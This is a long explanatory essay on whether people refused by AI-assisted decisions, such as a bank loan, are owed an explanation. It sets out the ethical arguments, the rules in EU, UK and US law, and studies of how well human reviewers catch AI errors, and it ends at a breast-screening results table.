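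Zerilli and colleagues object to explanations that describe a system's internal workings, not to a right to an explanation. If someone asks why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, we say that she is saving to buy a house. An account of her neurons would be more detailed but of no use. Judges and officials likewise justify their decisions by citing a few beliefs and aims. Zerilli and colleagues want the same kind of explanation from machines. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 called for a "full and satisfactory explanation" from any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life. Such a rule could keep better tools out of fields where people cannot give such an explanation either.

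Two replies defend a higher standard for AI. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but argues that they are opaque in similar and fairly stable ways. Their prejudices are familiar, so others know what to look for. AI systems learn from very different data, change quickly and may discriminate in new ways. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that algorithms should meet higher standards than people in some situations. Scale could be another reason for a higher standard, since a credit checker who dislikes unshaven men affects only the applicants he meets, whereas a quirk in a widely used model affects applicants at every bank that uses it.

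The intuition that people are easier to understand is less trustworthy. According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that people tolerate opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them. This is a good reason to examine officers' explanations more sceptically, but not to demand less from officers who use AI, since it does not help the shop owner to learn that an unaided officer might have refused her for equally obscure reasons.

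The double-standard objection does little to weaken Coeckelbergh's argument, which does not require explaining the internal workings either. The answer about 48% and 40% is the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence the bank should have that the explanation is true, and Hill's argument supports requiring more when a machine made the recommendation.

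### When the system is much more accurate

Microsoft presented a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO in October 2026 (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. In the same report, the system scored 80% and doctors 47% on cases from American emergency departments.

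These results seriously challenge the demand for explanations. Of the 304 patients, the system would have diagnosed about 252 correctly, and the doctors with reference materials about 109. A hospital that ignored every recommendation its doctors could not explain might lose many of the 143 additional correct diagnoses. Few patients would want that, however much they value a good conversation with their doctor.

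The comparison is limited because the doctors were general practitioners and internists, while hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, as 박 notes. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would fare better. MAI-DxO is also not a pure case of accuracy without explanation, because it works like a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests step by step. A doctor who is told to suspect a rare disease can often test for it and then give the patient the result as a reason.

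Still, some opaque systems will be much better than the people who use them, and it can be right to follow those. Baum and colleagues accept this for self-driving cars, if the cars prove clearly safer than human drivers and there is no time to explain a handover. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that operate autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who follows such a system can at least tell the patient how well it performs on similar cases, what else she considered and why she thinks it wise to act.

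In lending, the advantage in accuracy may be much smaller, and comparing the models alone can be misleading. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the bank might replace its model, which makes 50 errors, with a simpler one that makes 55 but allows officers to explain each refusal. Wrongly refused applicants could then point out mistakes, as the shop owner did with her summer income. The bank would end up with fewer errors than before if more than five refusals were corrected, after subtracting any cases in which a persuasive applicant talks an officer into a loan that later defaults. Which model leads to fewer errors depends on these numbers, so a bank cannot justify an opaque model by its accuracy alone.

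### Which explanation, and from whom?

Given these objections, the bank needs to give only a fairly modest explanation. It can leave out how the model calculates and most of what went into the score. It should give the main reasons for this refusal in terms the shop owner understands, and they must be the bank's actual reasons. She also needs enough detail to notice if a figure is wrong or doesn't fit her business. If the bank relied on a score that nobody can break down, it should say so and give her its evidence that the score is reliable for shops like hers. The law may entitle her to more or less than this.

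A loan officer can explain what she found in the file and why she followed the recommendation, but someone else has to explain why the limit is 40% and say whether anyone tested the model on seasonal businesses. Coeckelbergh finds it controversial to hold a collective agent, such as an organisation, morally responsible. A duty to give reasons doesn't raise the same difficulty, because organisations routinely do this through people who speak for them. The shop owner needs someone who knows the grounds for the refusal and can get it changed if they turn out to be wrong, and that person need not be the loan officer.

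The bank can therefore answer the applicant on the officer's behalf, as long as it doesn't make up the reasons afterwards, but it can't understand the decision for her. If specialists who understand the model send the applicant an accurate letter a week later, the officer still refused the loan without knowing why. The bank can train the officer and show her the system's reasons before she decides. Or it can let the specialists decide and put their names on the refusal, since the officer's approval adds nothing if she only passes on a result that other people understand.

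## What can the affected person demand in law?

The shop owner may have a legal right to the bank's reasons, depending on where she lives, what the loan is for and, in much of Europe, how much the loan officer contributed to the refusal. These details barely affect the moral case for an explanation.

She could demand three separate things: an explanation of the grounds for the refusal, a review of her application by a person with the power to grant the loan, and a chance to contest the refusal by submitting objections and evidence that somebody has to consider.

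Each of these is much less useful without the others. A reviewer who sees only the winter accounts will probably confirm the refusal. The shop owner won't think of sending last summer's takings unless she learns from an explanation that her winter income counted against her. Her objection will change nothing if it goes to a call centre whose staff cannot reopen the case.

We assume she runs the shop in her own name. Data protection law protects people, so a limited company applying for the same loan could not use most of these rights.

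### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

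Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. If it made a solely automated decision about them, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

An applicant whose file an officer really examined has a weaker position. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for solely automated decisions, so she can argue that it covers hers too, but the bank can argue that it doesn't. Article 22 gives her no right to a review or to contest the refusal. She can still obtain her data, probably including the score and the officer's notes about her, and have errors corrected. If a clerk entered somebody else's missed payments in her file, the bank must remove them, but the GDPR doesn't oblige it to reconsider a refusal that an officer based on them.

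So a great deal depends on which decisions count as solely automated. Courts have interpreted the phrase more broadly than many companies hoped.

### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

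In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, rejected that argument (case C-634/21). It held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

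The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain the logic of a score it had not calculated and might not understand. The agency understood the score but would not have to explain it to her, because it would not have made a decision.

Suppose the shop owner's bank buys its scores from an agency, and the bank's officers refused 196 of the last 200 applicants with a low score. The agency could hardly deny that the bank draws strongly on the score. But the Court did not set a percentage, and a bank whose officers lend to a third of the applicants with low scores would have a better case for denying it.

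The ruling's implications for a bank that calculates scores itself are less clear. The Court's reasoning about what counts as a decision could also apply to an internal score. But the gap is smaller in that case, because one organisation knows both how the system works and why the officer refused, and a court can examine directly whether the officer took a real part in the decision.

### What an explanation must contain

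The Court considered explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the reason was an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked, but the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

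An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least sufficient reasons for not giving it. The court responsible for enforcing that finding wanted to know what the company now had to do in practice, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU.

The CJEU answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the one reported to CK, the company also had to explain the discrepancy.

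SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the Court suggested it could be appropriate to explain a decision by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Baum and colleagues thought such explanations insufficient because they don't show which facts counted against someone. The Court's standard is more flexible than theirs, but it still requires that the person be able to understand and challenge the decision.

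Giving the shop owner a list of 200 variables with their weights would fail this test. "We consider your income, debts and payment history" would probably fail too, because it could describe any applicant. The bank could comply by telling her that her debt payments exceeded its limit of 40% of income and that the system had counted only her winter income, so that she could see at once what was wrong.

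Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's to decide what must be disclosed. A national law cannot exclude all trade secrets from the right of access in advance, as Austria's did in principle.

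### How much must a person do?

Companies could easily avoid Article 22 if a signature were enough to take a decision outside its scope. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this problem on 4 April 2023 in cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that software had only flagged suspicious behaviour, and employees in its risk team had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had believed this in 2021.

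The appeal court treated the deactivations of the drivers' accounts as solely automated because Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. The drivers had received standardised messages, and nobody at Uber had discussed the allegations with them before the deactivations. Uber also had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its employees had.

Other rulings that day concerned drivers' requests for information. The court ordered Uber to explain automated decisions such as those about fares and ride allocation. Ola assigned its drivers fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, and the court ordered it to explain how it used them in automated decisions. Both companies had invoked trade secrecy, but the court rejected that argument on these points.

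Drawing on the rulings against Uber, the shop owner's lawyer might ask the bank whether anyone phoned her before the refusal, whether it can show that the officer knew how the score worked, and whether the refusal letter contains a sentence about her shop. If the answer to all three is no, the bank will struggle to prove that the officer did more than approve the score.

She may be able to find evidence herself. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people can ask when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data, although usually not which employees did so. If the log shows a score at 10:14, a refusal at 10:16 and nobody opening the accounts in between, she has a good argument that Article 22 applies after all.

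Regulators can act on a larger scale. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations, in a case that began with French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the investigation, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) adds that the Dutch authority found Uber had not properly informed the drivers. Uber is appealing and says people now take part in these decisions.

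The 2023 rulings are more useful than the fine for interpreting what counts as meaningful human involvement. The fine concerned decisions in which no person took part, and those are easy to recognise. Employees on Uber's risk team had a procedure to follow, which is much closer to the situation of a loan officer with eight minutes per file.

### An explanation of AI-assisted decisions

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation whether or not a human took part in the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main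 elements of the decision.

In the shop owner's case, the bank would have to explain how the score influenced the officer and why the officer refused the loan. This is close to what Coeckelbergh thinks a decision-maker owes the affected person. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision or a hearing, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to such an explanation.

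The affected person will probably have to wait to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and formally began to apply in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet.

For consumer loans, the EU already has a stronger rule. Its 2023 directive on consumer credit requires member states to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give her own view and have the lender review both the assessment and its decision. The lender cannot avoid these duties by having an officer sign the decision, because they apply whenever such processing is involved.

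The directive protects only people who borrow for private purposes. The shop owner could make all three demands if she asked the same bank for a loan to buy a family car, but she cannot rely on the directive when she asks for a loan to keep her shop open.

### Did the GDPR change in 2026?

As of early December 2026, Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR are unchanged. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The change would have allowed a company to treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision.

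Member states were sceptical. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, a compromise text that circulated among member states early in the year appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose political groups were far apart that month, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

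The right of access may be more at risk than Article 22. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Credit applicants also depend on such requests, since a person who cannot see her data will struggle to show that a decision was wrong or that nobody examined it.

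### Britain's rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles. They have applied since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A contains the test of meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts decisions made without that involvement when they rely on special categories of data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22D lets the government make regulations about when human involvement is meaningful.

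The main change is that organisations in Britain no longer need a special justification for automating a decision. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* describes this as a relaxation of the old rules for everything except special category data. A bank in the EU has to find an exception before its software alone can refuse anyone, whereas a bank in Britain may usually let the software decide, provided it offers the safeguards afterwards.

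Much will depend on how the government uses Article 22D. Before the bill became law, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that ministers could waive restrictions where a person cannot practicably influence a new technology. That would be backwards, because applicants need more protection from systems that are harder to oversee.

The safeguards in Article 22C do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring process that falls outside the rules because people take the final decision on each candidate. But an employer that reviews only the high scorers and lets software reject the rest has to offer the rejected candidates the safeguards. People who only helped to design the scoring model do not count as involved in its decisions.

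Where someone has a right to human review, the regulator expects organisations to give reviewers training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers, and to record when reviewers override the AI and why (ICO, *Human review*). A bank would have trouble meeting this standard if it sent the shop owner's objection back to the officer who refused her and allowed another eight minutes for the review.

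### The parliamentary committee's report

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded that these protections are inadequate. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people often don't know that AI affects them and that existing law is "patchy and confused". It also criticised technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

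The committee addressed the same problem as the Amsterdam court, writing that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). A person who reviews an automated result should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view.

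The committee's 20 recommendations include a dedicated AI law and a regulator that could take systems off the market. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI with significant effects on people. They would also have to give a full and comprehensible explanation "of what it is being used for", according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

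The wording matters because a bank could truthfully explain that it uses AI to estimate the risk of default without telling the shop owner why it refused her. Crick similarly notes that a general explanation of a system may not help someone understand an individual case. Disclosure would still be useful to people who don't suspect that a system assessed them.

None of this is law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

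### The duty to inquire

People affected by decisions of British public authorities may have another argument, which comes from a dispute about schools. The council of Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council could not select the pupils in time, judged its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

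The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister in 1976. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew of the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without their help.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that when an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, officials have a duty to inquire into the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How far they must go depends on the law they act under and how heavily they rely on the system.

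A commercial bank is not normally subject to this duty. But suppose the shop owner applies to her council for a local business grant, and an official rejects her because an AI system ranked her low. If the council relied heavily on the ranking and never asked whether the system could assess seasonal businesses, it may have lacked information central to its decision. Meaningful human involvement would not be a defence, because the complaint is that the official did not know enough.

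The solicitors' firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns in *AI in local decision making* that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where important inputs came from or how good they were.

Courts leave authorities a lot of freedom, which makes the shop owner's case harder. In a 2014 case about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that an authority decides for itself which inquiries to make. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with those inquiries, not merely because further questions would have been sensible. A council that had read a competent evaluation of the system might therefore win, even if the evaluation barely covered ice cream shops.

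The legal scholar Paul Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and questions whether the usual standard is strict enough. Huq replies that courts can keep that standard, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more it needs information about the system to decide rationally. This seems plausible, but it concerns how judges should apply an old precedent, and it leaves them considerable room to disagree about when reliance is heavy.

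Even if the claim succeeded, the court could set the rejection aside and the council would have to decide again after proper inquiries, but it might then reject the application for better reasons. The duty to inquire therefore mainly gives the affected person a way to contest a decision in court, rather than a right to an explanation.

### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rules, known as Regulation B, apply whether a person or a machine decides on a credit application. The lender must generally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them.

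Small businesses have nearly the same rights as consumers if their revenue is $1 million a year or less. Larger businesses may have to ask for the reasons in writing. So the shop owner would probably have a right to the reasons for the decision on her business loan, which the EU's consumer credit directive would not give her.

A lender may not explain a refusal merely by saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B also covers decisions that combine scoring and human judgement. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must relate to factors that the system scored, and the lender may not search the file afterwards for a more acceptable reason. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused her, the reasons must relate to what the officer considered.

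In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises consumer lending, took the position that lenders using complex models must still give specific reasons for refusing someone credit, even if they do not understand their own algorithms. On this reading, a lender that cannot find out why its system recommends refusal should not use the system to refuse people.

However, a valid reason can be very short. The commentary allows lenders to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The shop owner might learn only that the reason was "income" and assume the bank thought she earned too little over the whole year. The explanation the EU's Court of Justice required for CK would tell her more.

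The Act does not require the lender to reconsider the application either. If the refusal relied on a report from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her see the report and dispute errors in it. The agency then has to investigate, but the lender can stand by its refusal.

Some states have gone further. In 2024, Colorado passed a law covering important decisions, including those on loans, in which AI was a substantial factor. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers systems that materially influence a decision, even if a person makes the decision. Applicants who are refused will be able to correct wrong data and, within limits, have a person reconsider the decision.

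Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from the same date, but the rules don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. IAPP's *Algorithmic Bosses*, slides from a 2026 conference, breaks meaningful human review into the same parts and excludes rubber-stamping. Human review that meets this standard could therefore remove an applicant's rights under California's rules, but it would not do so in Colorado.

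### What a signature can cost the applicant

The table compares what the shop owner could demand when the system refuses her by itself and when the officer takes a meaningful part in the decision.

| Law | The system refuses alone | The officer takes a meaningful part |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Her data and an explanation of the logic; usually human intervention and a way to contest | Her data and corrections; an explanation is uncertain |
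| AI Act, Article 86, probably from December 2027 | An explanation, where other EU law does not already provide one | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| EU consumer credit directive, for private loans only | Explanation, a chance to give her view, and review | The same |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | None of these safeguards; her data and corrections |
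| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main specific reasons | The same |

In the EU, the *SCHUFA* ruling may also give her rights against the agency if the bank buys a score from it and draws strongly on that score.

The loss is clearest in Britain, where an applicant can have fewer safeguards when an officer reviews her application than when software alone decides. Suppose the officer spends ten careful minutes on the file but knows nothing about seaside businesses, and refuses the loan because income is falling. The bank then owes the shop owner none of the safeguards in Article 22C. If software alone had refused her, the bank would have had to inform her, hear her objections and let a person reconsider.

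One can argue that a second review would repeat work, since a person has already considered the shop owner's case. At most, that justifies taking away her right to a review. She still needs an explanation and a chance to respond, just as much as an applicant whom software refused. The officer considered only what was in the file, and the shop owner had no reason to add her summer accounts until she knew what had gone wrong.

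Extending those rights need not take much staff time. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a year and officers spend ten minutes on each, or about 1,670 hours in total. The bank refuses 2,000 applicants, and 5% of them contest the decision. If each of these 100 cases takes an hour, the bank's reviewing time rises by about 6%. These figures are invented, and more people might complain if they received better explanations, but some of the additional complaints would be justified.

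With the same figures, full automation would save the bank the 1,670 hours and leave it with only the 100 contested cases. It therefore has little reason to pay for thorough checks just to avoid the safeguards. It might be tempted instead to cut each check to one minute and call that meaningful human involvement. That should fail in law, as it did for Uber. But in practice the shop owner would first have to suspect that the officer had hardly looked, then obtain the evidence and persuade a regulator or a court.

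Colorado's new law and the EU's consumer credit directive avoid this problem because an applicant's rights depend on the system's part in the decision. She can ask what was wrong with her file without having to prove how long the officer looked at it. Lawmakers who prefer the British approach rely on the officer's check to protect applicants before a refusal, including the many who would never complain. How well that check protects them depends on whether officers notice when the system is wrong.

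## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, and does having to answer for them help?

A loan officer can protect the shop owner from a wrong recommendation only if she notices the mistake. In experiments, reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes, miss many others and sometimes reject correct advice. Most of the recent studies come from medicine, where researchers usually know the correct answer. But a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Automation bias in the AI Act* describes a similar difficulty in hiring, where people disagree about what the unbiased outcome would have been, so it is hard to tell whether the system misled an overseer.

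### A system that gradually failed

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 German-speaking physicians and 18 German-speaking final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system recommended an answer for each recording, and the researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in tests. In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. The recommendations were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

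Participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly, but only 58% of the last ten. The system was wrong about all of the last ten, and there were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with it 42% of the time. They would have made some, but not all, of those mistakes without any advice. Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, and these first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Once the system became unreliable, participants did worse after seeing its advice than before.

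Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own unaided answers dropped sooner, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI.

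The researchers expected people to resist bad advice better if they committed to an answer first, a technique known as cognitive forcing, but it didn't help. On the last ten recordings, participants who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. A bank that makes officers write down their own view before showing them the score might therefore benefit less than expected. But each group had only 24 people, and for the last ten recordings the researchers also paired every sound with the image of a different sound, so it is unclear what caused the difference.

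The participants' decisions were also less accurate than the system's recommendations. At the start, the system was right nine times out of ten, and the participants were right about eight times. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer rejects more wrong recommendations than correct ones. Suppose the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors but rejects a share *f* of its correct recommendations. Her review helps if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and she catches half its errors, she must reject fewer than 2.6% of its correct recommendations to reduce errors overall. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%.

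Real malfunctions may be subtler than a fall to zero. Doctors in a hospital can examine the patient, but they are also tired and short of time. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should share the accountability, because hospitals and developers can watch for changes across many patients. At the bank, this would be the job of the technician who watches the scores of whole groups.

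### Wrong advice from a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from bad AI advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

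About 70% of the physicians in the study consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The reviewers who graded the answers did not know which group each physician was in. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If those errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large.

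This result may show the effect of wrong information in general rather than automation bias. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, and such a group might have done just as badly. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice* (2026) provides some evidence for this reading. It describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI system or a human specialist.

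The trial therefore can't establish automation bias in particular. The physicians' failure to catch the errors is still a problem for oversight, whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. The bank could warn its officers about computers if they defer to computers in particular, but if they defer to any confident adviser, they need help telling which recommendations are doubtful.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which researchers tried to give doctors that help. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with serious errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case, both derived from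 three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

The researchers call the traffic light a nudge, but it also gives a second opinion about the case, and the trial can't separate the two effects. A second opinion is useful only if the other models don't miss the same things as the first one. If the bank bought three more scoring models that were all trained on data from people with monthly salaries, they might all show a green light for refusing the ice cream shop.

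The evidence on whether feedback and explanations help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes is discouraging. *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении*, a Russian news report (Хусаинов, 2026), describes two online experiments that Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute ran with 223 physicians. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system classified each fictional patient as more or less sensitive to the drug. The physician then decided whether to prescribe it and learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following a wrong classification even though the recoveries contradicted it. In one of the experiments, participants failed to recognise that the drug had no effect.

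AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians worked with deliberately biased AI predictions. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So the bank shouldn't assume that an officer who sees the system's reasons will spot the bad ones. The explanation may be more useful to the shop owner, who knows things about her business that the officer doesn't.

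### Bankers and a discriminatory system

The study closest to the loan officer's situation is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, half from banking and half from human resources. The bankers chose one loan applicant from each of twelve pairs.

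The applications came from real people, and small amounts of real money were at stake. The researchers had earlier lent 528 members of the public 100 units each of experimental currency, worth €4.30. Each loan grew to 300 units, and the borrower decided how much to send back. A banker's pay depended on how much one of her chosen applicants returned. In the hiring version, pay depended on how many sums the chosen applicant had solved in five minutes.

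Some professionals decided alone, and the rest had recommendations from one of two types of model. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" model ignored both. The researchers told participants which type they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the discriminatory model favoured men and disadvantaged Italian applicants. The fair model removed the gender bias, but participants still preferred some nationalities to others.

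However, the professionals ignored much of the model's useful advice, even though they picked up some of its prejudice. When the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they still chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard advice from software, rather than automation bias.

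Under-reliance also occurs in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases, but also cases in which clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make an error. So a bank can't assume its officers err in only one direction. An officer who often overrides the system may be careful, or may prefer applicants who resemble her.

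Thirteen of the professionals also took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they rarely found out how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight by individuals is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends monitoring results and giving decision-makers data about their performance and possible biases.

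In the experiment, the bankers saw only six characteristics of each applicant and couldn't phone anyone or ask for last summer's accounts. Much of a good loan officer's value comes from such inquiries, though an officer with eight minutes per file may not make them either.

### Why breast screening went better

The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

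| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women it correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
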